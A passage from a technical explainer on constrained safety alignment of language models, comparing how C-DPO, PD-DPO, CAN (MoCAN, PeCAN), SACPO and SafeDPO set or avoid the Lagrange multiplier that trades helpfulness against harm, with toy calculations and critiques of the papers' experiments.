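C-DPO doesn't relabel pairs the way its theory requires. Liu and colleagues prove that DPO finds the tilted policy for a given λ if the labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, a response that scores Δ points higher should win with probability σ(Δ), so a response with only a slightly higher score should often lose. To save computation, they always label the higher-scoring response as the winner, so the labels record which response scored higher but not by how much.

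The toy case shows why the size matters. With β = 1 and λ = 0.4, response A scores 0.2 points higher than response B, so random labels would prefer A 55% of the time. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) says that DPO is meant to match the true difference in scores, which here would produce a model that gives A 55% of the time, with an expected cost of 0.10. But if A wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the model's preference for A grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the DPO loss reaches zero only when the gap between the preferred and rejected responses is infinite, so training has no natural stopping point. The toy model therefore drifts towards always giving A, and its expected cost towards 1.

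If λ is slightly above 0.5, B wins every comparison and the expected cost drifts towards −1. With a threshold of zero, the update would therefore push λ back and forth across 0.5, which is the correct value, and a plot of λ would look like convergence. But every model along the way would give one of the two responses almost every time, while the right policy gives them equally often.

This effect is weaker on a real dataset, where thousands of pairs change their labels at different values of λ, so the average cost falls in many small steps instead of one large one. DPO also stops after a fixed number of steps, so every gap stays finite. Some λ will then bring the average close to the threshold, but partly because the model puts most of its probability on the harmful response for some prompts and on the safe one for others. The tilted policy would split its probability more evenly on both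 kinds of prompt.

One remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that is smallest at a fixed gap, so training does not keep widening the gap. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, cites a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid overfitting. But IPO aims for the same gap in every pair, so it does not restore the lost information either. In the toy case, it would give an expected cost of 0.24 for any λ below 0.5 and −0.24 for any λ above, so it could never meet a threshold of −0.6. A better fix is to count each pair twice, once in each order, with weights of σ(Δ) and 1 − σ(Δ). The loss is then smallest when the model's gap equals Δ. The scores are already on file, so this needs no further sampling or random draws.

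The other departure is that the λ update has no floor at zero, which Huang and colleagues objected to. The missing floor probably made no difference in this experiment, because λ stayed near 0.4.

Sampling hides much of the damage from the labels. C-DPO updates λ using the measured cost of the trained network, whatever loss produced it, so it can still find a λ that brings that network's cost near the threshold. But this λ depends on the whole procedure, including the one-sided labels and the number of DPO steps, and need not equal the optimal λ of the original problem. A developer who computed λ from the tilted policy and then trained as C-DPO does could miss the limit by a wide margin.

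### A language model in place of the reward model

C-DPO also loses one of DPO's advantages, as Liu and colleagues concede, because it depends on separate reward and cost models throughout. Du and colleagues aim to remove both models with primal-dual DPO (PD-DPO). Their method uses two sets of human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness, and keeps the original human labels.

The derivation starts from the formula for the tilted policy π_λ, rearranged in the same way as for DPO:

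r(y) − λc(y) = β·log[π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Solving for the cost gives

c(y) = (1/λ)·( r(y) − β·log[π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)] ) + another prompt term

People judge response y₁ more harmful than y₂ with probability σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)), and in this difference the prompt term cancels. The reward r is still unknown. But a model π_r, trained by ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, already contains it: β·log[π_r(y)/π_ref(y)] equals r(y) up to a prompt term. With this in place of r, the reference model cancels as well, and the loss for a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response becomes

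−log σ( (β/λ)·log[π_r(y₁)/π(y₁)] − (β/λ)·log[π_r(y₂)/π(y₂)] )

In the toy case, π_r produces A with odds of e to 1, and A's cost is 2 points higher than B's. The loss is smallest when the log-odds of A fall from 1 to 1 − 2λ, which exactly matches the tilted policy. Changing λ changes only the coefficient β/λ. With a small λ the model stays close to π_r, and with a large λ the harmfulness labels move it further away. At λ = 0 the formula divides by zero, but the correct policy is π_r.

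Du and colleagues leave the original reference model in their loss, which obscures a connection to earlier work. Without that term, the formula is the ordinary DPO loss with the safer response preferred, π_r as the reference model and β/λ as the KL coefficient. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* had already derived this loss for the second stage of its method, SACPO, which trains for helpfulness first and safety second. Du and colleagues criticize SACPO for requiring the optimal λ in advance. The criticism is fair, but at any fixed λ the two methods solve the same problem. They differ in where the safety training starts, since SACPO continues from the helpful model, whereas PD-DPO fine-tunes the original reference model.

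Safe RLHF and C-DPO each train three models: a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. PD-DPO trains two. The memory saving is clearest against Safe RLHF, which runs its reward and cost models alongside PPO, while C-DPO uses them only before and after each DPO run. Liu and colleagues fitted their experiment on a single 40 GB graphics processor by training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Du and colleagues used a single 96 GB processor for most of their experiments.

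The quality of π_r affects safety as well as helpfulness. Du and colleagues trained it on all of their roughly 27,000 helpfulness comparisons and then on 10%, 5% and 1% of them, with λ = 3 each time. Using 1% of the data instead of all of it lowered the final model's average reward from 0.14 to −0.69 and its average cost from −10.60 to −12.12. Changing an earlier training stage therefore changed the expected cost even though λ stayed the same.

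### What the proof asks for

The version of PD-DPO with a convergence guarantee runs for K rounds. In each round, the developer trains a model with the current λ and draws N responses from it, and M annotators label each response safe or unsafe. If 75 of 100 annotators call a response unsafe, its estimated cost is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. The developer then averages the estimated costs of all N responses and uses the result in the usual update of λ.

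This estimate needs no cost model, but it fails when annotators all agree. If all 100 call a response unsafe, the formula gives an infinite cost. The proof avoids this by assuming that true costs lie in a known range and that M is large enough to make unanimous labels very unlikely. For costs between −1 and 1, responses of 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the proof's condition on M requires more than 70,000 labels per response.

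Most of that comes from a cautious step in the proof, which covers every response the model could give, although covering only the sampled responses would be enough. With as many sampled responses as C-DPO used and 90% confidence, each response would need about 100 labels if costs lie within ±1, and over 3,000 if they lie within ±3. The average costs in the C-DPO experiment alone ranged from −12 to 12. Du and colleagues did not attempt this, and say that collecting human feedback online is expensive.

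The algorithm also needs a number ρ known to be at least the Slater bound on the optimal λ, and it keeps λ between 0 and 2ρ. The factor of two lets the proof limit the violation. A model that exceeds the threshold by v can beat the best permitted objective by at most ρv, so a penalty of 2ρv leaves a net loss of at least ρv. In practice, Du and colleagues treat the upper limit as a setting to tune.

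The output is one of the K models, picked at random, and the guarantee covers only the average over that draw. One part of the possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many complete training runs. Other parts depend on N, M and how well the stored comparisons cover the responses that matter. Du and colleagues remove the dependence on coverage in a further version, but only by having people compare new responses from the model in every round.

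The proof also restricts the search to models whose implied rewards and costs stay within fixed bounds. This restriction would prevent the runaway gaps that one-sided labels can cause, which can also occur in PD-DPO when each stored pair has a single label. The experiments omit the restriction and rely on stopping after three passes over the data.

### The versions that ran

Du and colleagues tested two simpler versions. The first fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and trains once for each value. It is the only variant of C-DPO or PD-DPO here that takes no samples from the model to set λ, but it doesn't use the threshold either. At λ = 3, the average cost on the test prompts was −10.60, below the threshold of zero in the problem they set out to solve. The correct λ would leave no such slack, so by this measure λ = 3 is too high.

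The second version, PD-DPO-adaLag, is the 20-step run mentioned earlier, which starts from the λ = 2 model. It replaces the annotators with a public cost model from the Safe RLHF project, which scores responses from the current model. It updates the logarithm of λ, as in Safe RLHF, with a cap of 10. The settings list 16 prompts per processor on four processors, so with one response per prompt, the 20 steps use at most 1,280 responses, about a fiftieth of what C-DPO used.

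Du and colleagues ran this version with four thresholds. The table restates their scores as costs, so that lower means safer.

| Threshold | Average cost on test prompts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

A looser limit gives more reward and more harm, as expected, but the numbers are not what a working constraint would produce. Raising the threshold from 1.495 to 1.5 increased the average reward by 5.7 points. In three of the four runs, the test cost is also well above the threshold, though the test used a different cost model from the one that guided λ, and the two may not share a scale.

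These figures are hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' finding that the moving λ greatly improved on the λ = 2 model. At their chosen threshold of 1.495, the model in the table is both less helpful and more harmful than the one with λ fixed at 3, on the same test set and with the same scorers. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence that 20 steps are enough to find a good λ.

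### What each version needs

| Version | Samples from the trained model to set λ | Models to train | Data and models to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | 4,000 responses in each of 15 rounds | Reward model and cost model (public ones in the experiment), then one language model per round | Stored pairs with their scores; every round's model, for the final choice |
| PD-DPO, version with a proof | N responses per round, with M human labels each | π_r once, then one language model per round | Both sets of comparisons; all K models, for the random draw |
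| PD-DPO, fixed λ | None | π_r once, then one language model per λ | Both sets of comparisons |
| PD-DPO-adaLag | At most 1,280 responses over 20 steps | π_r, the λ = 2 model, then 20 more steps | Both sets of comparisons; a public cost model |

The methods in three of these rows sample from the model because they need the expected cost of the tilted policy to update λ, and they estimate it by training a model to approximate that policy and measuring the model's cost. The alternative is to calculate the cost from the formula for the tilted policy, without any training. Latham and Moharrami do this for fixed comparisons, but they assume that the expected cost can be evaluated exactly. This is feasible for a short list of candidate responses but a substantial assumption for free text. Huang and colleagues write the dual function in a form that involves only the reference model, so a developer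 can estimate it from responses sampled and scored before training starts.

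## How can the multiplier be computed once, before training?

Huang and colleagues published constrained alignment via dualization (CAN) in May 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS that year. CAN first finds the λ that minimises the dual function, then trains the language model once with that λ fixed. This prevents λ and the model from repeatedly changing in response to each other, as they can in Safe RLHF. Li and colleagues credit the approach with more stable training in practice.

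### A dual function that needs only the reference model

The dual function D(λ) is the highest value that the Lagrangian L can take for a given λ, and the tilted policy π_λ is the policy that reaches it. Putting π_λ into L therefore gives D(λ). The logarithm of the tilted policy's formula is

ln[π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = (r − λc)/β − ln Z_λ(x)

The KL divergence between π_λ and π_ref is the average of the left-hand side over π_λ's own responses. Averaging the right-hand side and multiplying by β gives

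β·KL(π_λ ‖ π_ref) = E_λ[r − λc] − β·E_x[ln Z_λ(x)]

where E_λ is an average over the tilted policy's responses and E_x an average over prompts. The Lagrangian is E_λ[r − λc] − β·KL + λd, so the term E_λ[r − λc] appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This leaves

D(λ) = β·E_x[ln Z_λ(x)] + λd

The cancelled term was the only one that required responses from the tilted policy. Z_λ(x), which makes the tilted probabilities sum to one, equals the reference model's average of exp((r − λc)/β). Writing it out and moving λd inside the exponential gives

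D(λ) = β·E_x[ ln E_ref[ exp( (r − λ(c − d))/β ) ] ]

A developer can estimate the right-hand side from scored samples of the reference model. Huang and colleagues derive it using a formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983, but it also follows from the cancellation above alone.

In the toy case with β = 1 and d = −0.6, D(λ) is ln(½e^(1−λ) + ½e^λ) − 0.6λ. It equals 0.62 at λ = 0, 0.007 at λ = 1.19 and 0.16 at λ = 2. The minimum is at λ = 1.19, as expected, and its value matches the best objective within the limit. The policy that gives A 20% of the time achieves this objective, with an expected reward of 0.2 minus a KL divergence of 0.193, or 0.007.

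Huang and colleagues correctly describe D as having a closed form, but there is generally no formula for the λ that minimizes it. In the toy case, one can solve for the best λ by hand. With many prompts, λ appears in thousands of different exponentials and can't be isolated, so the developer has to search for it numerically. The search is over a single number and involves no training.

### Slope and curvature

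D is convex, meaning that it never bends downward, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. For any one policy, L is a straight line in λ with a slope of d − E[c]. D(λ) is the height of the highest of these lines at each λ, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upward. (The proof in the paper has "minimum" where it should have "maximum", but the conclusion is correct.)

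At each λ, the highest line is the one that belongs to π_λ, so D has the slope of that line:

D′(λ) = d − E_λ[c]

The slope of the curve is the slack in the constraint. At the bottom of the curve, the slope is zero and the policy meets the limit exactly. If the slope is already positive at λ = 0, the limit does not bind, and the search stops there because λ cannot be negative.

Differentiating again gives the curvature:

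D″(λ) = E_x[Var_λ(c)]/β

Var_λ(c) is the variance of the cost among the tilted policy's responses to the same prompt. Because the slope is d − E_λ[c], the curvature is also the rate at which the expected cost falls as λ rises. Raising λ moves probability from harmful responses to safer ones for the same prompt, so it has no effect on a prompt whose responses all have the same cost. Differences in cost between prompts do not contribute to this variance, since training cannot change what users ask.

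The curvature explains why a small β makes the expected cost sensitive to λ. In the toy case at λ = 0.5, the policy splits evenly between costs of 1 and −1, so the variance is 1. The expected cost then falls at a rate of 1 point per unit of λ when β = 1, and 10 points per unit when β = 0.1.

If the average variance is positive at the optimum, only one λ is optimal. With several safety limits, each with its own multiplier, the optimal multipliers are unique only if the costs differ from one another. If two cost models always agreed, the developer could shift weight freely from one multiplier to the other. Huang and colleagues give the general condition but tested only one limit because they lacked suitable data for more.

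### Reweighting stored responses

The search needs the tilted policy's expected cost at each trial value of λ. Suppose the reference model has given n responses to each of many prompts, and the scorers have given each response a reward and a cost. The developer then goes through these steps:

1. For each prompt, give response i the weight exp((rᵢ − λcᵢ)/β), divided by the sum of the same expression over all n responses to that prompt.
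2. Average the costs using these weights, then average the results over prompts. This gives an estimate Ê[c] of the tilted policy's expected cost.
3. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η·(Ê[c] − d)).
4. Return to step 1 with the new λ, and stop once λ has settled.

The weights in step 1 come from a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The stored responses came from the reference model, so the weights adjust how much each one counts according to whether the tilted policy would give it more or less often. Step 3 is the basic update again, with Ê[c] in place of a measurement on a trained model.

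In the toy case, suppose the stored responses are half A and half B, with β = 1, d = −0.6 and a step size of 1.

| λ | Weight on A | Estimated cost | Excess over d | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1.06 | 0.25 | −0.51 | 0.09 | 1.15 |
| 1.15 | 0.21 | −0.57 | 0.03 | 1.18 |
| 1.18 | 0.20 | −0.59 | 0.01 | 1.19 |

The reweighted average of the stored costs changes with λ, unlike the plain average, so the update converges. Each step leaves about a third of the remaining error. This agrees with the theory, which predicts that a step near the optimum multiplies the error by 1 − η·D″ = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

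The search uses the same stored responses at every step, so it has none of the noise that comes from drawing a new sample for each update. It converges to the λ that is best for those responses. Any error in that λ comes from the sample, the scores or the assumption that training will reach the tilted policy, and further steps will not remove it.

The step size still needs care. Huang and colleagues report rapid convergence on real data from λ = 1 with a step size of one. But in their table of predicted safety margins, raising λ from 0.35 to 0.50 lowers the predicted cost by 1.11 points, or 7.4 points per unit of λ. At that slope, the update in step 3 settles only if the step size is below about 0.27 (2 divided by 7.4). With a larger step size, λ keeps jumping from one side of the answer to the other.

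The step size in their convergence proof, β/G, where G is the largest possible absolute cost, does not solve this either. A cost between −G and G can have a variance as high as G², so the step that is safe in the worst case is β/G². With β = 0.1 and G = 20, that step is 0.00025, which would make the search needlessly slow.

With a single λ, bisection is simpler. The developer starts with a range that must contain the right λ, checks whether the estimated cost at the midpoint is above or below d, and keeps the half that contains the right λ. Twenty checks narrow a range of width 10 to about 0.00001, and there is no step size to choose.

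### Why too few responses give the wrong λ

The estimate in step 2 is biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions differs from the true expected cost even when the reference responses are a fair sample. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces this bias, but adding more prompts does not, because the same bias recurs in every prompt.

This happens because the weights must sum to one within each prompt's sample, whatever the sample contains. Suppose a developer stores four responses to each prompt in the toy case. In one sample out of 16, all four are A. A then gets all the weight, however large λ is, and the estimated cost is 1. In another one out of 16, all four are B, and the estimate is −1. These two samples are equally likely, but their errors do not cancel. The true cost at λ = 1.19 is −0.6, so the estimate is 1.6 too high for an all-A sample and only 0.4 too low for an all-B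 sample. Over all possible samples of four, the average estimate is −0.47. λ = 1.19 therefore appears too small, and the search keeps raising it.

The table shows where the search ends up for d = −0.6, given so many prompts that luck averages out.

| Responses per prompt | λ |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No finite value |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 1.29 |
| 128 | 1.20 |
| Exact answer | 1.19 |

With one response per prompt, the softmax gives that response a weight of one, so λ has no effect. With two, a quarter of the samples are all A, so the average estimate never falls below −0.5 and the search never reaches the threshold. An ordinary preference dataset has two responses per comparison, which is enough for DPO training but generally not for this calculation, so the developer has to draw many more responses from the reference model.

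The error with four responses is large enough to matter. At λ = 1.45, the tilted policy has an expected cost of −0.74, well inside the limit, and gives the helpful answer 13% of the time when the limit allows 20%.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with a real model. They scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then recomputed λ from smaller portions of the data. Beyond about 600 prompts, λ hardly changed, at least for reasonably large margins. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, λ was too high, especially for the strictest margins. They recommend prioritizing the number of responses per prompt over the number of prompts.

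They describe the resulting λ as conservative, which is fair for strict margins but risky as a general rule. Too small a sample tends to pull the estimated cost towards the reference model's average. If the limit requires a model safer than the reference model, the estimated cost is too high and so is λ. If the limit allows a more harmful model, both can be too low. In the toy case with d = 0.4, reward-only training would end at a cost of 0.46, slightly over the limit, so λ should be about 0.08. With four responses per prompt, the estimated cost at λ = 0 is 0.36, so the search would return λ = 0 and the tilted policy would exceed the limit.

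This type of bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, but the number of responses needed depends on how far the tilted policy is from the reference model. With two possible responses, 128 samples are plenty. Free text is harder, particularly at β = 0.1, the value Huang and colleagues used for their model-based experiments. At that setting, a response that scores one point below the best in its sample gets a weight about 22,000 times smaller. If the combined scores of 128 responses are spread over several points, the weighted average for that prompt depends on one or two of them. The estimate also cannot fall below the cost of the safest stored response, even if the tilted policy's true cost is lower because it favours an even safer response that the reference model would give once in 10,000 attempts.

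A λ that stops changing as n approaches 128 is therefore reassuring but not conclusive. One can also count how many responses carry most of the weight for each prompt, and collect more responses if the count is usually one.

### MoCAN

Huang and colleagues turned the two stages into a full training procedure in two versions. MoCAN, the model-based version, is for developers who already have a reward model and a cost model. It works as follows:

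1. Sample many responses to each prompt from the reference model, and score them for reward and cost.
2. Average the costs to estimate E_ref[c], and subtract the chosen margin b to get the threshold d.
3. Find the λ ≥ 0 that minimises the estimated D.
4. Take pairs of responses to the same prompt and relabel them using the combined score r − λc.
5. Train the language model once with DPO on the relabelled pairs.

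The pairs in step 4 can come from the reference model or from an existing preference dataset. MoCAN labels them at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. C-DPO's theory requires this too, but its implementation does not do it. The difference matters mainly for pairs with similar scores, since at a gap of 5 points the random label agrees with the higher score more than 99% of the time.

Step 5 must use the same KL coefficient β as step 3, since the computed λ is correct only for that β. In principle PPO could replace DPO in the last step, but Huang and colleagues chose DPO because PPO is less stable and more sensitive to its settings.

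The experiments started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, as Safe RLHF did, and used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. The prompts and pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs that people judged separately for helpfulness and safety. DPO made three passes over the data and trained small add-on matrices rather than all the weights. For eight margins, the models' measured safety was close to the predictions, though sometimes below them.

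In comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, MoCAN models were the safest at any given level of helpfulness among the methods tested, which included Beaver-v1 and DPO on helpfulness or safety alone. This result supports training on the combined score, but it is only indirect evidence about the calculation of λ, because a developer could have produced the same models by trying the same eight values without it. The calculation is useful because it indicates in advance which of the eight values meets a given margin.

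MoCAN also depends on its two scorers to set λ, label the pairs and, in part of the evaluation, grade the result. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the scorers have a limited effect under certain conditions, including that the trained model is not too far from the reference model.

### PeCAN: the same calculation without scorers

The second version, PeCAN, is for developers who have human comparisons but no reward or cost model. It replaces both models with the scores implicit in DPO-trained models. PD-DPO later replaced the reward model in the same way.

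The developer first trains two models with DPO, one on the helpfulness labels (π_r) and one on the safety labels (π_s). Neither is the final product. For any response, the two log-ratios

u_r = ln(π_r/π_ref)  and  u_s = ln(π_s/π_ref)

then take over from the scorers. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, β·u_r equals the reward and β·u_s equals the cost with its sign reversed. The developer samples responses from the reference model as before, but records the log-probability of each response under all three models instead of scoring it. The search then looks for the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

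E_x[ ln E_ref[ exp( u_r + λ·(u_s + k − b/β) ) ] ]

Here k is the KL divergence of the reference model from the safety model, KL(π_ref ‖ π_s). It equals the average of −u_s over the reference model's responses, so u_s + k measures how much safer a response is than the reference model's average. Once λ is known, the developer relabels the pairs using β·(u_r + λ·u_s) and runs DPO a third time to get the final model.

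In the toy case with β = 1, the helpfulness model produces A rather than B with odds of e to 1. The safety model does so with odds of 1 to e², because A scores 2 points worse than B on safety. The combined odds are e·(e⁻²)^λ, or exp(1 − 2λ), the same as under the tilted policy. PeCAN would therefore find the same λ as MoCAN if both preliminary models were perfect.

PeCAN works only with margins, because the unknown prompt terms would not cancel under a fixed threshold. A margin of 1 means one point on the Bradley–Terry scale of safety judgements.

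The developer can also use preliminary models that somebody else trained, possibly with different KL coefficients. The formula then needs an extra factor for each model, the ratio of that model's coefficient to β. The developer must know these coefficients because each one sets the scale of an implicit score. If the safety model's real coefficient is twice the assumed one, the real cost differences are all twice the calculated ones.

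PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in the experiments, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to imperfect preliminary models. On test pairs, the log-ratios gave less reliable probabilities of which response people would prefer than the reward and cost models did. Length may add to the problem. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token in the same direction adds up to 3 over 300 tokens, which changes the response's weight by a factor of about 20. The softmax in the search is very sensitive to such errors, even when they hardly affect which of two responses ranks higher.

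*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports using MoCAN and PeCAN as baselines, with the settings from their official code, so other researchers have been able to run both versions.

### What the calculation costs

Computing λ in advance does not reduce the number of responses a developer has to generate. The 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each come to 128,000 responses, more than twice the 60,000 that C-DPO sampled over its whole run. Using 600 prompts with 100 responses each would match C-DPO's total, but Huang and colleagues varied the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt separately, so they did not show that this combination is enough.

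The saving comes from less training. C-DPO ran DPO 15 times to produce one model, while MoCAN runs it once and PeCAN three times. Sampling is also easier to organise. All 128,000 responses come from one fixed model, so a developer can generate them on many machines at once, whereas C-DPO has to finish training each model before sampling from it.

Huang and colleagues report about 15 hours to align each 7B model (7 billion parameters) on a single A6000, an Nvidia graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. They do not break the figure down into sampling, scoring and training. They put the saving over earlier constrained methods at 25% or more, but the comparison behind this number is loose:

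| Method | Running time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MoCAN, PeCAN | About 15 hours per model | Reported, one A6000 |
| Constrained RLHF (Moskovitz and colleagues) | 20 hours per run | Reported, one A100 |
| Safe RLHF | 40–60 hours | Estimate: two to three times Constrained RLHF |
| C-DPO | None given | Hardware reported, one 40 GB A100 |

The 25% saving is the difference between 15 and 20 hours. But Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a far smaller model, on a different task and a faster processor, so the two times are not comparable. The figure for Safe RLHF is an extrapolation from that run, based on both methods using PPO and Safe RLHF having a much larger dataset. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same data with each method. The number of training runs is better evidence of the saving, which by that measure appears much larger than 25% compared with C-DPO.

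Once the developer has the samples, finding λ takes little compute because one search covers all prompts. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the same duality at inference time, steering the model's word choice without changing its weights. Its method avoids an iterative search for λ on the grounds that inference leaves too little compute for one.

### One dataset for many limits

The stored responses and their scores depend on the prompts, the reference model and the two scorers, but not on λ, d or β. Those enter only when the developer computes the weights and compares the result with the threshold. The developer can therefore try a stricter limit or a different KL coefficient by rerunning the search on the same stored scores, which Huang and colleagues list as one of the advantages of their approach.

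The toy case has a formula that makes the separation visible. For any threshold that binds,

λ = ½·(1 + β·ln[(1 − d)/(1 + d)])

The two stored responses and their scores determine the form of this expression, and the developer can substitute any values of d and β. For example, λ is 0.65 when d = −0.3 and β = 0.5. With C-DPO, the developer would have to start a new series of training runs to find this value.

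A developer can also plot the predicted cost for a range of λ before choosing a limit. Huang and colleagues computed λ for margins from −1.4, which lets the model become more harmful than the reference model, to 5.4. Raising the margin from 0.1 to 1.2 increased λ from 0.35 to 0.50, while the smaller step from 4.5 to 5.4 increased it from 1.25 to 2.0. By the curvature formula, λ rose faster because the variance of the cost had shrunk. Once the policy mostly gives safe responses, there is little harm left to remove, so each further point of safety requires a much larger increase in λ and probably reduces helpfulness more. The finite sample may exaggerate the effect, since the predicted cost can never fall below that of the safest stored responses.

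A smaller β or a stricter limit puts more of the weight on fewer responses, so a sample large enough for one setting may be too small for another. The developer should repeat the check on the weights for each new setting.

Other changes require new data. A developer who replaces the cost model can reuse the old responses but must score them again. A new set of prompts requires new responses as well. So does a new reference model, because the weights correct only for the difference between the tilted policy and the model that produced the sample. Safe RLHF changed all three between rounds, so computing λ in advance for each of its rounds would require collecting the full sample three times.

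## What happens when the multiplier is fixed by hand or removed?

Computing λ in advance takes tens of thousands of scored responses. Methods that skip this step and pick a value by hand need some other protection against a bad choice.

### Helpfulness first, safety second

Wachi, Tran and colleagues released SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization) in April 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS that December. Training for helpfulness and then for safety can work because the formula for the tilted policy, leaving out the normalisation, splits into two factors:

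π_ref · exp((r − λc)/β) = [π_ref · exp(r/β)] · exp(−c/(β/λ))

The part in brackets is the ideal result of training for helpfulness alone. The last factor describes the safety round, in which the helpful model is the reference model and β/λ is the KL coefficient, as in PD-DPO. λ appears only in that ratio.

The two rounds can use different data and different algorithms. Wachi and colleagues tried DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs. In the safety round, DPO worked well but KTO did much worse, and they left explaining why to future work.

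In theory, both orders of the rounds should lead to the same tilted policy. The order usually made little difference in the experiments, but some settings gave noticeably different results, especially running the safety round first with a ratio of 0.01. In those settings, at least one of the orders must have failed to reach that policy.

The safety round also can't correct for errors in the helpfulness round before it. In the toy case with β = 1, ideal helpfulness training gives A odds of e to 1 over B, and a ratio of 0.84 then brings the expected cost to −0.6. If the first round overshoots and leaves A with odds of e³ to 1, the same safety round ends at an expected cost of 0.30. Wachi and colleagues list being able to start from somebody else's aligned model as an advantage of SACPO, but a developer who does this doesn't know how far the first round went.

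### Choosing λ by sweeping and merging

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* describes the choice of λ as unresolved. Wachi and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for the helpfulness-first runs and trained models with a wide range of β/λ values. GPT-4 compared each model with the starting model, Alpaca-7B, on 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 red-team prompts for safety. Changing the ratio traded helpfulness against safety, and the SACPO models that used DPO for safety beat Safe RLHF on both.

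These results show that a sweep can find a good balance, but win rates don't identify the right λ for a given limit. With 83 prompts, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

A variant called P-SACPO needs only two trained models. One is the helpful model, which corresponds to λ = 0. The other has gone through a safety round with a deliberately high λ. Wachi and colleagues set β/λ to 0.01 for that round, which means λ = 10 at β = 0.1. They then averaged the two models' weights, giving the safer model a share q of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

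There is good reason to expect averaging the weights to give sensible results. Averaging the logarithms of the two models' response probabilities instead, and then normalising, would give exactly the tilted policy for q times the high λ. The three mixtures would then correspond to λ = 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Averaging weights only approximates this, and Du and colleagues point out that P-SACPO has no theoretical guarantee. In the experiments, it worked better than merging a helpfulness-only model with a safety-only model. The same argument suggests this is because the simpler merge weakens the reward as it adds safety.

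The developer still has to choose q by sampling from each merged model and measuring its cost, but trying another q requires no further training.

### The gap in SACPO's error bound

Wachi and colleagues prove upper limits on how much SACPO can lose in helpfulness and how far it can exceed the safety limit. Both bounds grow exponentially with

(2/β) · (error in the learned scores + B·|λ* − λ̂|)

where λ̂ is the multiplier the developer used, λ* is the optimal one and B is the largest possible size of a score. With β = 0.1, B = 1 and a gap of 0.5 between the multipliers, the gap alone contributes a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. More preference data reduces the error in the scores but has no effect on the gap.

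In criticizing SACPO, Du and colleagues also say that this gap can be unbounded. That claim is slightly too strong, because the theorems assume λ̂ lies between zero and the cap that follows from Slater's condition. The cap can be very large, though, and nothing in SACPO makes the gap smaller.

The gap matters less for safety than it appears to from the formula. The theorem about violations assumes a check has already shown that the trained model's average estimated cost is within the limit. If so, the true violation is at most the average error of the cost estimates on the model's own responses, whatever λ was. The gap appears in the formula only because the proof restates that error in terms of the optimal policy's responses. If a model trained with a badly chosen λ passes the check, it is mainly the model's helpfulness that suffers. But the check normally requires responses from the trained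 model.

### SafeDPO: a rule for every response

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating λ by changing the constraint. It returns to the stricter goal that Dai and colleagues had given up, in which every response must have a cost of at most zero. The later conference version (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ideal policy for this goal gives unsafe responses a probability of zero and weights the safe ones by exp(r/β), as in ordinary preference training.

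Adding a third response shows the difference from a limit on expected cost. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and a new response C equally often, with β = 1. C is both useful (r = 0.8) and safe (c = −0.2).

- With a limit of zero on the expected cost, the best λ is about 0.36, and the tilted policy still gives the harmful response A a third of the time. The low cost of B makes up for it.
- SafeDPO's ideal policy never gives A. It gives C 69% of the time and B 31%.
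- Raising λ towards infinity also eliminates A, but it eliminates C as well, because B has the lowest cost.

SafeDPO's rule differs from an expected-cost limit with a very high λ because it depends only on whether a response is safe or unsafe, not on how far its score is below or above zero. The rule therefore gives an evasive answer no advantage over a useful safe one.

The training procedure needs helpfulness comparisons and a safe or unsafe label for each response. It processes the stored pairs as follows:

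1. If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
2. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them, so that the safe one becomes the preferred response.
3. If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

Training consists of one run of DPO on the remaining pairs, with no reward model, cost model or sampling. The one-sided labels that distort C-DPO are correct for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, because the unsafe response's probability should fall to zero and the gap between the two should grow without limit.

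Discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe removes data about which of two harmful answers is worse. If a prompt has no other pairs, the model gets no direct training on that prompt. In the first round of Safe RLHF, 44% of pairs were of this kind.

Real training stops long before any gap is infinite, so SafeDPO adds a margin Δ to the loss for pairs with a safe response y_s and an unsafe response y_u:

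−log σ( β·log[π(y_s)/π_ref(y_s)] − β·log[π(y_u)/π_ref(y_u)] − Δ )

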